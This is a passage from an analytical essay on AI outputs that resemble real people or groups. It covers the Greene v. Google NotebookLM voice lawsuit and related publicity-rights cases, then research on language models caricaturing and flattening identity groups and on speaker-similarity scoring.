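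In January 2026, Greene sued Google in a California state court. His lawyers' *Complaint* (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2026) alleges that Google used his voice to develop NotebookLM and deliberately made the male host sound like him. A Google spokesperson called the allegations baseless and told the *Washington Post* that the voice is "based on a paid professional actor Google hired". The accounts conflict over what Google did, but the voice could sound like Greene's even if it is an actor's natural voice.

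There is good evidence that some people recognised Greene. Friends, relatives and co-workers wrote to him unprompted. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote that one host "sounded eerily like" him. Mike Pesca, a podcast host who once worked with Greene and identifies the voices in commercials as a hobby, told the *Post* that he recognised Greene at once.

It is much less clear how many people would hear Greene in the voice. Listeners who hear him have a reason to write to him, while those who hear nobody in particular do not. Other users have compared the hosts to the technology podcaster Leo Laporte, or to Dax Shepard and Monica Padman of the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. The complaint also cites a review from a travel-industry site as a comparison with Greene, but the quoted passage mentions only the "flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer". NPR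 makes *Morning Edition*, but the reviewer recognised a type of broadcaster rather than Greene himself, which helps Google more than Greene.

Greene was struck by the host's speech habits as much as the sound of the voice. In an interview carried by WYSO (2026), an Ohio public radio station, he said he heard his own phrases and ways of stressing words, and mentioned that he says "um" and "like" too often. The filler words are weak evidence on their own, because his complaint describes them as part of what makes NotebookLM stand out from other AI tools, and the travel-site reviewer noticed them in the podcast as a whole. The way the host stresses words could be more distinctive.

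### What Greene says he lost

Greene claims several setbacks, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is the loss of licensing deals, because other companies may now associate his voice with Google and avoid it. There is a market for such deals. The text-to-speech company Speechify signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and MrBeast for synthetic versions of their voices. But Greene says that, with rare exceptions, he keeps his likeness for his own projects, so he has probably lost less in fees than someone who licenses their voice regularly.

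He also argues that podcasts in his voice compete with his real ones. They might, but an Audio Overview usually discusses a user's own documents, and few people would play a summary of their lecture notes instead of a political talk show. In the complaint, he blames delays to two of his programmes on the time and money he spent investigating Google. The delays are a real harm, but they would have been the same if the investigation had cleared the company.

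The loss of control is a more convincing harm than the loss of fees, partly because Greene keeps his voice for his own projects. NotebookLM lets any user generate speech in a voice that some listeners take to be his. He told the *Post* that he had read about people using such podcasts to spread conspiracy theories, and that it troubled him to hear a voice so like his own used that way. A journalist's income depends on listeners' trust, so he has a reason to care even if no client has yet turned him down.

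### The forensic estimate

Greene's side also commissioned a test from an unnamed voice-recognition company. The company compared the male host's voice with recordings of Greene from *Morning Edition* and from his later programme, *Left, Right & Center*. According to the complaint by Boies Schiller Flexner, the test gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Greene's voice was used to train the software. The company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

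The midpoint of the rating scale is zero, and the *Post* reports that any positive score means the voices are similar. A rating of 53% to 60% is therefore not the probability that Google trained on Greene's voice. To interpret the rating, a court would need to know how often two different people score above 50%, and the complaint does not include that figure.

The company's chief executive concluded from the high score that the model "was trained on DAVID GREENE's voice", but a hired actor who sounds like Greene would also raise the score. The VoiceBox model that Kim and colleagues retrained shows that a high similarity score does not prove that a model was trained on a voice, although VoiceBox was given a short sample of each voice.

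The test also has a selection effect, since the company chose Greene because listeners had already picked him out. Suppose one in a thousand pairs of different men would pass the threshold, and 5,000 men with roughly the right accent present podcasts or radio programmes. About five of them would pass by chance, and listeners would probably notice the best known.

The company compared the male host with other NPR hosts and found little or no similarity, so the score probably does not just reflect how NPR presenters sound. A comparison with Google's actor would be even more useful. If the actor's ordinary speech matches the synthetic voice much better than Greene's does, Google's account becomes much more likely. If Greene's speech matches better, someone may have directed the actor or adjusted the model to sound more like Greene.

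Greene's lawyers also filed audio clips for comparison. They uploaded two excerpts from *Left, Right & Center* to NotebookLM and had the synthetic hosts discuss them. Using the show's own material makes the comparison easy to follow, but it may also make the host seem more like Greene, because both discuss the same political stories in the same conversational format. Documents on an unrelated subject would test the voice more fairly.

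### What memorization tests could add to the case

NotebookLM's male host makes new remarks about whatever the user uploaded, so near-copy matching would probably find fragments at most. In *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Reply in Support of Motion to Remand* (2026), Greene's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner accept that NotebookLM may contain "some memorized snippets of actual recordings" but base the claim on imitation.

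Membership inference could be more useful, because Greene also alleges that Google trained on his recordings, and a positive result would support that allegation. A negative result would support Google's account of how it made the voice, but the voice would still sound like Greene to the people who wrote to him.

Greene sometimes confuses the two questions in the complaint. He argues that his voice and mannerisms "cannot and would not" appear in the podcasts unless they had been in the training data. But a model trained on the performance of Midler's backup singer could sound like Midler without any recordings of Midler in its training data. Greene makes a better argument elsewhere in the complaint, where he objects to the resemblance "regardless of the precise technical means used".

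### Output and input

In March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, and that the Copyright Act therefore displaced his claims under California law. If this argument had succeeded, the case would have been about copied recordings instead of whose voice listeners hear.

This argument was awkward for Google, which has fought copyright suits by denying that a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. Greene's lawyers asked the judge, Charles Breyer, to stop Google from taking both positions. Breyer declined, partly because the lawyers had raised the point too late and partly because no court had accepted the positions they cited.

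Greene won anyway. On 23 July Breyer sent the case back to the state court, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). Copyright displaces a state claim only if the claim's subject matter falls within copyright and the rights it asserts are equivalent to a copyright owner's. Breyer found that Google had failed on the first point, so he did not need to consider the second. He relied on a line of earlier cases:

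| Case | What the defendant used | Did copyright displace the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| *Laws v. Sony* | A licensed sample of a singer's recording, in a Jennifer Lopez song | Yes |
| *Fleet v. CBS* | An actor's performance in a film | Yes |
| *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* | A photograph of surfers, in a clothing catalogue | No |
| *Midler v. Ford* | A new recording by a sound-alike | No |
| *Greene v. Google* | A synthetic voice | No |

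The first three cases involve reproduction of an existing work, so a test for copying would flag all three. Copyright law displaced two of the claims, but not the one in *Downing*. Breyer asked what each plaintiff objected to. The singer in *Laws* objected to the use of her recording, which Sony had licensed. The surfers in *Downing* objected to appearing in a clothing company's catalogue. Buying the photograph from the photographer did not give the company the right to profit from the surfers' names and faces.

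Greene objected to the use of his voice in general. Breyer reasoned that a voice, unlike a particular performance, is not fixed in any medium, so no recording can contain all of it. Google argued that *Midler* concerned a human imitator. Breyer responded that the ruling covers the imitation of voices generally, and described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

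The order settles which court should hear the case. Breyer took Greene's allegations as pleaded and did not decide whether the host sounds like Greene. He also said that any part of the unfair-competition claim that treated copying itself as unlawful would still fall under copyright law.

Google then tried to end the case in the state court by filing a demurrer, an objection that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if everything he alleges is true. A judge overruled it, Coats (2026) reported on 29 October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Greene can therefore seek evidence, but the judge did not decide whether his allegations are true.

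Much may depend on whether Google intended to imitate Greene. In *Midler*, the agency told the singer to copy Midler's record, while Google has admitted only to hiring an actor. That admission is weaker evidence than Greene's lawyers suggest when they say it makes this an "open-and-shut Midler identity case". Casting notes, instructions to the actor or internal messages that mention Greene would be far better evidence. Greene could lose under *Midler* if Google chose the actor without thinking of him, even if many listeners think the voice is his.

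James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told the *Post* that Greene does not necessarily have to prove that Google trained on his voice or that the two voices are identical. But Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his to affect his reputation or his chance to profit from his voice. A survey of listeners who don't know about the lawsuit would address this more directly than the forensic rating.

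### Other disputed voices

AI outputs that don't infringe copyright can still break other laws. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) describes a suit against Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated voices. The judge dismissed copyright claims over the voices because they were new recordings that mimicked the originals without reproducing them. But the judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims under New York's privacy statute, which forbids unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice. A test that looks only for near-copies would miss the harm alleged in those privacy claims.

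OpenAI defended its Sky voice much as Google defends NotebookLM's, by saying that it had hired an actor and had not imitated anyone. But OpenAI had approached Scarlett Johansson, as the advertising agency had approached Midler, while Greene alleges that Google never approached him. That supports his claim that he did not consent, but it also removes one sign that Google intended to imitate him.

In Scarlett Johansson's case, the three conditions for harm are easier to assess than OpenAI's motives. Some listeners recognised her in OpenAI's Sky voice, and she had not agreed to the use of a voice like hers. The likely setback was that she appeared to be associated with a product she had not chosen to promote. As with any hired sound-alike, a memorization test might have matched Sky only to recordings of the actress hired to voice it, who had consented.

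Courts outside the United States have also begun to consider synthetic voices. The Tokyo District Court ruled on 30 September 2026 in a case about the voice of the Japanese actor Kenjiro Tsuda. Reports differ on whether the court found that Tsuda's own rights had been infringed, so the ruling is a poor guide to how Japanese law treats an imitated voice.

### Songs from licensed music

Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports a proposed class action in Massachusetts federal court against Suno, a company whose AI model generates songs on request. Isbell, a Grammy-winning musician, and several others accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting the attributes by which people identify musicians.

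A model said to be trained only on licensed music allegedly still imitates named artists. If so, licensing the training data does not by itself prevent imitation. A record company can license a recording it owns even if the singer never agreed to let a model generate new songs in her voice. The developer would then have permission to copy the recording but not to imitate the singer.

The resemblance might also come from tribute acts or session singers in the licensed music who sound like the artist, or from an earlier model that learned from unlicensed recordings. In either case, a search of the licensed catalogue for the artist's own recordings could find none. The model still needs some information that connects the artist's name with a sound, because a name alone does not describe a voice.

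A song with its own tune and words would pass a test for copied melodies even if fans immediately recognized a singer's voice in it. ACE-Step sometimes seemed to copy a melody without the voice, so song generators need tests for both melody and voice. The musicians' suit survived an attempt to dismiss it in November 2026, but the decision was procedural and does not establish that Suno's songs resemble anyone.

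### Edited photographs and borrowed names

In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. Such a picture can humiliate the person in it if they, or someone who knows them, can tell who it is, even if nobody believes it is genuine. The victims need not be famous, because the user supplies the photograph.

When someone uploads a photograph of a person and uses a model to sexualise it, a memorization test could miss the harm because the photograph may not be in the training data. Comparing the output with the uploaded photograph would find a close match, but harmless edits would match closely too. An edit that changes the background may share more with the original than a sexualised one does. To tell harmful edits from harmless ones, a tester has to look at what the edit shows and whether the person pictured agreed to it.

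Using a person's name can harm them even without their face or voice. Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, drew objections for using living experts' names. When AI-generated advice appears under an editor's name, readers may assume that she wrote it, approved it or was paid for it. The advice may damage her reputation if it is bad, or replace work she would have sold if it is good.

When an AI tool comments on drafts under a real editor's name, near-copy matching could find sentences taken from her books, but it would miss advice in entirely new words. The new advice may harm her more, because it attributes to her opinions she has never held. The developer can prevent most of the harm by removing her name, since few readers would recognise an editor from general comments on a draft.

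### Nobody owns a style

The broadest defence of resemblance is that no one owns a style. Artists learn by imitation, and everyone else would be worse off if one novelist could stop them from writing short sentences. For this reason, copyright law doesn't protect style. Adam Eisgrau, who directs AI copyright policy for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, applies a version of this defence to Greene's case. He told the *Post* that Greene may lose if a jury finds that NotebookLM's voice is fundamentally "an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery".

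Some of what listeners now recognise in Greene's delivery came from other broadcasters, who presumably learned it from someone else. As a child he imitated Lanny Frattare, the announcer for Pittsburgh's baseball team. At NPR an older correspondent, Don Gonyea, mentored him, and he learned to sound conversational by imagining a friend in the room.

A person can be recognisable even if each of his habits is common. Many people have a warm baritone, pause before questions, or say "like" too often, but the combination may still identify one man. The defence that the voice is generic is strong if listeners say "that's an NPR host", but if they independently name Greene, it is weak, and the low scores for other NPR hosts count against it.

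The defence works better for writing and painting than for voices. An illustrator may lose commissions to pictures in her style that are sold under another name, with no suggestion that she made them, but she could also lose commissions to a talented human rival. Her complaint is much stronger if buyers think the pictures are hers.

### A name as shorthand for a genre

Users often put an artist's name in a prompt because they lack the words for what they want. Someone who asks for a song like one by Jason Isbell may want acoustic guitar and lyrics about small towns, and have no interest in his voice. Musicians also use artists' names this way when they talk to each other. Banning artists' names in prompts would inconvenience these users without stopping anyone who can describe the artist in other words.

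A user might type Isbell's name as shorthand for a genre, but that does not excuse whatever the model produces. If the name only means a genre, the model can supply the guitar and the small towns in a voice that nobody would take for Isbell's. A developer could replace the name with a description of the genre before generating the song. If users then complain that the result no longer sounds like him, they wanted more than the genre when they typed his name.

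A company that advertises an artist's name as a feature has a weaker defense than a user who types the name into a prompt, because the company is using the name to sell a product. The right of publicity was meant to control that kind of use.

### The user made the output

Developers can argue that they only supply a general tool, and that the user picks the victim, uploads the photograph or recording, writes the request and publishes the result. People don't blame the maker of a word processor when someone uses it to forge a letter. Holding developers responsible for every output could also push them to monitor private requests or refuse legitimate ones, such as a patient's request to restore a voice lost to illness.

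The strength of this argument depends on who chose the resemblance. NotebookLM's users choose the documents, but Google chose the default voice, so Google can hardly blame users if that voice sounds like Greene. With a cloning tool, the user chooses the voice. With an image editor, the user chooses the photograph and asks for sexual content, but the developer decides whether the tool carries out such requests.

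A voice-cloning model gives most users a skill they lack, whereas a word processor adds little to a forger's ability. Developers can also limit some misuse by blocking selected voices, as Kim and colleagues did. The user may deserve most of the blame for a scam call, but the developer may still deserve some.

### Free expression and parody

Requiring consent for every likeness would let politicians block satire of themselves. It would also hinder biographies, historical dramas and news reports, whose subjects often have good reason to refuse. Some of this speech is valuable because it harms its target. If a parody persuades voters that a minister is a hypocrite, it harms the minister, and a free society should usually allow that.

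This defence is strongest when the output comments on the person it resembles. It is weaker for the NotebookLM host, which discusses lecture notes and company reports, not Greene, and for an advertisement that imitates a singer's voice to sell cookware. Both could make the same points in another voice, so protecting the person restricts little expression.

Labeling a parody can reduce deception without banning the work, because viewers can still enjoy it when they know it is a parody. But labels come off when people repost clips, and they don't help someone whose colleagues have seen her in a sexual picture marked as fake. The hardest cases are realistic fakes of public figures made as political satire, because the realism that makes them effective also makes them easy to mistake for news.

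### People who sound alike

A ruling against Google could also harm its actor. If the synthetic voice is close to his ordinary speech, he might be unable to sell his own voice because it resembles a better-known man's. The actress who voiced Sky was in much the same position when OpenAI withdrew her voice. Each additional famous voice that the law protected would exclude some actors who happened to sound like it, and the least famous actors would have the least protection.

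Courts have partly answered this by limiting liability to deliberate imitation, as in the case over a Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis look-alike. By the same reasoning, an actor could sell his natural voice but not an impression of Greene that a company passed off as Greene himself.

Limiting claims to deliberate imitation protects people who naturally sound like someone else, but it can leave people whom a developer harms by accident without a remedy. If Google never had Greene in mind, he may have no remedy even though his listeners are just as confused. A developer can still reduce the confusion without putting the voice actor out of work by stating clearly that the voice is synthetic, crediting the actor if he agrees, and no longer making that voice the default.

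## How imitation harms groups

A model can harm people even if nobody would recognise any one of them in its output. In November 2025, videos spread on TikTok in which fictional Black women boasted of selling their food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries. *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Kahlil Greene, 2026) reports that users made the videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and that Fox News covered them as real before issuing a correction. The videos could do harm without resembling any particular woman because viewers recognised a group in them. The right of publicity protects identifiable individuals, so it gives the group no claim.

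### Why a group has no record to match

Groups are a harder case for memorization tests than individuals. A tester who suspects that an output shows a certain woman can at least compare it with photographs of her, but a group has no photograph or recording of its own. The model imitates a pattern spread over thousands of records, and an output can follow that pattern closely without being similar to any one of them. Comparing the output with one member's records only tests whether it resembles that member.

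Removing data doesn't help much either. If a developer deletes everything by and about one speaker of a dialect, the model still learns the dialect from the others. Differential privacy, applied to each person's data as a whole, limits what a model learns from any individual, but by design it still lets the model learn what thousands of people have in common.

Outsiders also write much of the text about a group. A model may learn how "a blind person" talks from both a sighted novelist's blind narrator and a blind author's memoir, and the text rarely indicates whether its author is blind. So even if a tester could find every record that mentions a group, those records would be a poor guide to how its members speak.

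### Caricature, flattening and hostility

*Flattening* is the loss of variety within a group. A *caricature* also exaggerates the features that set the group apart. If a model simulates a hundred farmers and all of them mildly favour lower taxes, it has flattened farmers without caricaturing them. It has caricatured them if all hundred also mention the harvest in every answer.

Imitation can harm a group without being unkind. A filter for insults may catch a hostile statement such as "people from that town are lazy", which insults the group without imitating anyone in it. The same filter would pass a hundred polite, nearly identical answers from simulated residents of the town.

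Prejudiced judgement is a separate kind of harm, because the model imitates nobody when it judges a text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, as less professional than texts in standard English. Such ratings can keep a job applicant from getting an interview.

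### When every answer is plausible but the set is wrong

Suppose a researcher asks ten people from each of two groups how hard their lives are, on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (very hard), and then has a model simulate the same people:

| | Answers | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, real | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.2 | 1.56 |
| Group A, simulated | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
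| Group B, real | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 2.8 | 1.56 |
| Group B, simulated | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.8 | 0.16 |

Each simulated answer is one that at least two real members of the group gave, and the averages are exactly right. But the simulated answers leave out the people who find life easy or very hard.

Flattening also makes the groups look more different from each other. Statisticians measure how much of the variation in answers a group explains with

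$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups}+\text{variance within groups}}.$$

Each group's average is 0.2 from the overall average of 3, so the variance between groups is 0.04. Among the real people, $\eta^2$ is 0.04/1.60, or 2.5%. Among the simulated people, it is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Someone who saw only the simulation would think group membership explained eight times as much of the variance as it does.

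A memorization test should not flag these answers, because the model copied nothing. In Majhi and Bagchi's demonstration, the samples from the narrower bell curve were flattened in the same way, and the swap test correctly detected no copying.

### CoMPosT

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models in place of survey participants, so several teams have studied how well models portray groups. In *CoMPosT*, an early study, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) split caricature into two measurable parts. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, such as "a nonbinary person" or "a conservative", on a range of topics. They generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

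The first measure, *individuation*, is how well a classifier can tell a persona's texts from the default, which is what the model writes as just "a person". A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier learns to separate the persona from the default using 80% of the texts, and the score is its accuracy on the rest. Guessing would give 0.5. In the interviews, every persona scored above 0.95.

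A high score is not a fault in itself, since an 80-year-old may well have distinctive views on pensions. The second measure, *exaggeration*, therefore asks whether the features that mark the persona crowd out the topic. Cheng and colleagues also generated texts by the persona with no topic and texts on the topic with no persona. They found the words that distinguish these two sets and used them to define a direction $V$ that runs from topic to persona. If $c$ is the average similarity of a set of texts to $V$, the score is

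$$E=\frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}}-c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}}-c_{\text{topic only}}}.$$

For example, suppose $c$ is 0.4 for the persona on the topic, 0.1 for the topic alone and 0.7 for the persona alone. Then $E=0.3/0.6=0.5$, which means the texts are halfway between an ordinary comment on the topic and a self-description by the persona.

On the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. When the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4 writing as a nonbinary person wrote about identity instead. Exaggeration was worst on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and fell as topics became more specific.

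Researchers still use the test, and *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many AI agents, reproduces it. But the test can miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated woman had a low exaggeration score even though she enthused about her new vacuum cleaner. The test also compares the model only with itself, so if real members of a group do bring up their identity more often when they discuss health, an accurate simulation would score as exaggerated.

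### Comparing models with members and outsiders

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 human participants. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The models received the same questions and an instruction to speak from the perspective of a member.

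If a model portrays a group well, its answers should be closer to the members' than to the outsiders' imitations. Wang and colleagues measured closeness in six ways for each model. The table shows how often the model was significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Persona | What life is like for someone like you | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
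| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. This is how a sighted person might imagine a blind person thinks about immigration, when a blind person might just have a view on it.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that outsiders write most of the text that names these groups. White Americans seldom mention being white, and other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. A further experiment supports this. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of real Black men, presumably because people's names appear beside text they wrote themselves.

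Members' and outsiders' answers often did not differ significantly, so a model's answers being closer to the outsiders' can be a small error. The models' answers were not consistently closer to the outsiders' on tasks such as rating whether a message was offensive.

The evidence of flattening was more consistent, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. One non-binary participant, describing his life, explained that he used both "he" and "they", while the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three of the points. That figure may overstate the problem, because people rated their own answers while another model rated GPT-4's, using examples of only the first, third and fifth points. The measures based on wording and meaning don't have this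 weakness, and they also show less variety in the models' answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for likely text. This can't be the whole cause, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match real frequencies, including those of rare opinions. All four models were also later trained to follow instructions, which may have narrowed their answers. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output did not fix the flattening, because the model began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

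Imitating a group can distort research. A company that tests a product on simulated blind customers may build the wrong thing. Members of the group also lose a chance to speak for themselves. Wang and colleagues compare this practice to studies in which researchers blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones.

### Whether newer models do better

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four models could predict individual survey respondents' answers from their demographic details. It used two large surveys, one on American attitudes and one on values in 63 countries. The most capable model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

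In the American survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's real attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the real variation and, in one case, 67% of the simulated variation. These are extreme examples. The median increase was between 3 and 14 percentage points, excluding one set in which most of the output was invalid. The larger models were no better than the smallest.

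When Chen and colleagues write that models do not flatten groups, they mean that models do not erase the differences between groups. Their results are still compatible with a loss of variety within groups, which would raise $\eta^2$ as it does in the example with ten people. That loss isn't the only cause of the higher $\eta^2$, however, because the models also made the gaps between groups two to four times as wide as they really are. A marketing team that used the simulation to find the group keenest on something would have picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases.

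The models did much better when asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option rather than for one person's answer. For the American survey, the overall spread of answers then came close to the real one. Identity still explained too much of the variation, so a simulation can match a country as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it.

Giving a model more detail about people may not make its simulations of them more varied. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) found that richer descriptions made simulated people more alike. However, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, reports more variety when models received survey answers than when they received only demographic details. The kind of detail may matter more than the amount, because a person's own answers can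 contradict the typical traits that a label leads the model to produce.

### Dialects

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues asked Black Americans whether models mock their dialect. They showed three models a few real examples, then had them continue interviews and tweets in African American English. 228 Black Americans rated the models' continuations and the real ones from −2 to 2, without knowing which were which.

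On average, the raters did not find the models' interview passages mocking or offensive. They rated GPT-4o-mini's passages at 1.01 for sounding like something a Black American would say, and the real interviews at 0.39. Sandoval and colleagues find this encouraging, though they concede that some speakers may consider it excessive. A caricature would also be expected to sound more typical than real speech. Raters found Llama 3's tweets slightly mocking, with an average score of 0.14, compared with −0.79 for real tweets.

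Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted grammatical features instead of asking for ratings. They compared 272 interviews with real speakers to 1,000 invented ones from each of three models, also from 2024:

| Sentences per 10,000 that contain | Real speakers | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254, 159 and fewer than 1 |
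| Multiple negatives, as in "I don't never have no problems" | 515 | 188, 231 and 23 |

Two of the models overused the dialect's best-known word and underused a feature that is much more common in real speech, which fits the definition of caricature. The third also exaggerated one feature and neglected others. It hardly used either of those two, but it left out "is" or "are", as in "Your mama a weight-lifter", in 633 sentences per 10,000, compared with about 355 for real speakers. The low counts are weak evidence that the models can't produce the dialect, because the interview prompt asked for an African American speaker from a certain city and did not mention dialect.

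The invented life stories were also alike. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and found absent fathers, dangerous streets, and escape through basketball or the army, often described in the same phrases. The raters in the other study would have had trouble noticing this because they judged one passage at a time. A single story about a boy who loves basketball is unobjectionable, and many real people could tell it. But readers who see it repeatedly may come to believe that Black Americans have only one kind of life.

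### Invented people on video

The food-stamp videos ridiculed Black women and gave viewers false evidence about who receives benefits. According to Greene, white Americans make up 37% of recipients. Labelling the women as fictional would have removed the false evidence but not the ridicule.

*AI-generated protesters passed off as real Australians*, Summers's September 2026 fact-check for the news agency AAP, describes a different set of videos, posted by spam accounts on Facebook, that show invented Australians protesting against benefit fraud, halal meat and sharia law. The clips imitate ordinary Australians and use their authority to put pressure on Muslims. They also harm Australians who disagree, because politicians and neighbours may take the anger for public opinion.

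Invented people can also compete with real ones for money. *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (Hill, 2026) reports that both platforms are taking steps to remove AI-generated influencers that appear to use Black women's content without consent. Comparing videos could expose an account that puts an invented face on a real woman's video. An account that only imitates the speech, looks and humour of Black women in general has no original to find, but it can still attract followers and sponsors whom real creators need.

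### Indigenous art

Generated pictures in an Indigenous style can take income from Indigenous artists while falsely appearing to carry their community's authority. Suppose a shop sells a generated print as the work of a First Nations artist. The buyer pays for work connected to the artist's community but doesn't get it, and an artist from that community may lose the sale. The design could be new, so near-copy matching would find nothing.

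Indigenous artists already feel competition from AI. O’Malley (2026), in *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, interviewed Koyah Morgan-Banke, from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada. She is a fashion model and specialises in formline, a design tradition of the Pacific Northwest Coast. She says she now competes with computer-generated models for work. Her account is good evidence of competition, but it does not show how much income artists have lost or how often sellers pass off generated art as Indigenous.

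The law does little to protect a shared tradition. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control Over Their Work* reports that Australian law does not recognise Indigenous cultural and intellectual property as a legal right, although existing protections cover parts of it. A parliamentary committee on AI and copyright was due to report on 30 November 2026.

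Some Indigenous communities have their own rules about who may use a design or tell a story in paint, so the principle that nobody owns a style is harder to defend in their case than in a single painter's. An outsider who generates such a design breaks those rules even if no copyright exists. A narrower remedy would be to prevent sellers from making false claims about who made a work, which would not restrict anyone's style.

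### Who can judge a portrayal

Whether a portrayal of a group is accurate and whether it is offensive are different questions, and members of the group can't always answer the first from their own experience. A blind woman knows whether a simulated blind person offends her and whether it matches her own life. She doesn't necessarily know how opinions on immigration vary among blind people, so checking whether the simulation reflects that variation requires a survey.

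Members of a group also disagree about what is offensive. GPT-4o-mini's interview passages received an average mockery rating of −0.57, but an average can hide a minority who found some passages insulting, and Sandoval and colleagues print examples that drew the strongest possible rating. Recruiting members as judges is necessary but does not produce a single verdict. It also requires deciding who counts as a member, and well-meaning relatives are poor substitutes. Wang and colleagues note that people with autism have often wanted accommodation and less stigma, while caretakers and relatives may push for medical treatment.

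### When an accurate imitation is still wrong

An imitation could wrong a group even if it were perfectly accurate and misled no one about what the group is like. If the invented protesters had held the same views as Australians, in the right proportions, they would still have been false witnesses, because nobody had marched.

Consent can matter even when a portrayal is flattering. The Australian artist Peter Drew makes posters that present deceased people from racial minorities as "Aussies". In *An unconsenting medium*, Marshall Wong (2026) objects that Drew did not consult families beforehand or give communities a meaningful say in how the posters circulated and made money. Because the posters show real people, their relatives can at least be identified, but when a portrayal invents a member of a group, there is no particular person to ask for consent.

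The harm that imitation can do to a group does not mean that outsiders need permission to portray it. Novelists invent characters unlike themselves, and readers would lose a great deal if they stopped. When a character is openly fictional, the novelist isn't claiming to speak for anyone. The objection is much stronger when someone uses an imitation as evidence of what members think, or sells it as their work.

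### Refusing to portray a group

A developer could avoid all of these risks by having a model decline to imitate groups, but then a story set in Atlanta might have no character who speaks African American English, and a user who writes in the dialect might get her text back rewritten in another dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes models that already change the dialect into standard English without telling the user.

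Many Black Americans don't want a model to imitate African American English by default, but they don't want it to refuse to use the dialect either. In a survey of 104 people by Sandoval and colleagues, most preferred standard English for formal uses such as email, or wanted to choose for themselves. They were more open to the dialect in casual settings. A model serves a speaker by using the dialect when she asks for it, but may insult her if it starts using the dialect because it has guessed her race.

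Refusal is easier to justify when identity adds nothing to the task. Developers sometimes have a model answer as people of different races or genders just to collect a wider range of ideas. Wang and colleagues found that no model needed such prompts to produce its widest range. Random personal details, such as owning a cat named George, usually worked best.

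## How resemblance can be scored

Resemblance depends on a stated audience, so the most direct way to score an output is to ask that audience whom they recognise in it. This is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use software that compares the output with samples of the person and gives a score. The score is useful only to someone who knows how well it agrees with people's judgements and how often it is high for two unconnected people.

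### Speaker similarity scores

The standard measure for voices is the speaker similarity score. A speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers train it to give similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for recordings of different people. The score for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is usually the cosine of the angle between them,

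$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. To get a yes-or-no answer, a tester sets a threshold and counts any higher score as a match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that pass, but more pairs of recordings from the same person then fail.

Developers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review of research on identifying speakers, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a rate of 0.87% for a 2020 model and 0.39% for a later one on the same benchmark. They warn that such figures may not hold for other recordings. Errors rise when one recording is shouted or whispered, lasts only a few seconds, or comes from a different microphone.

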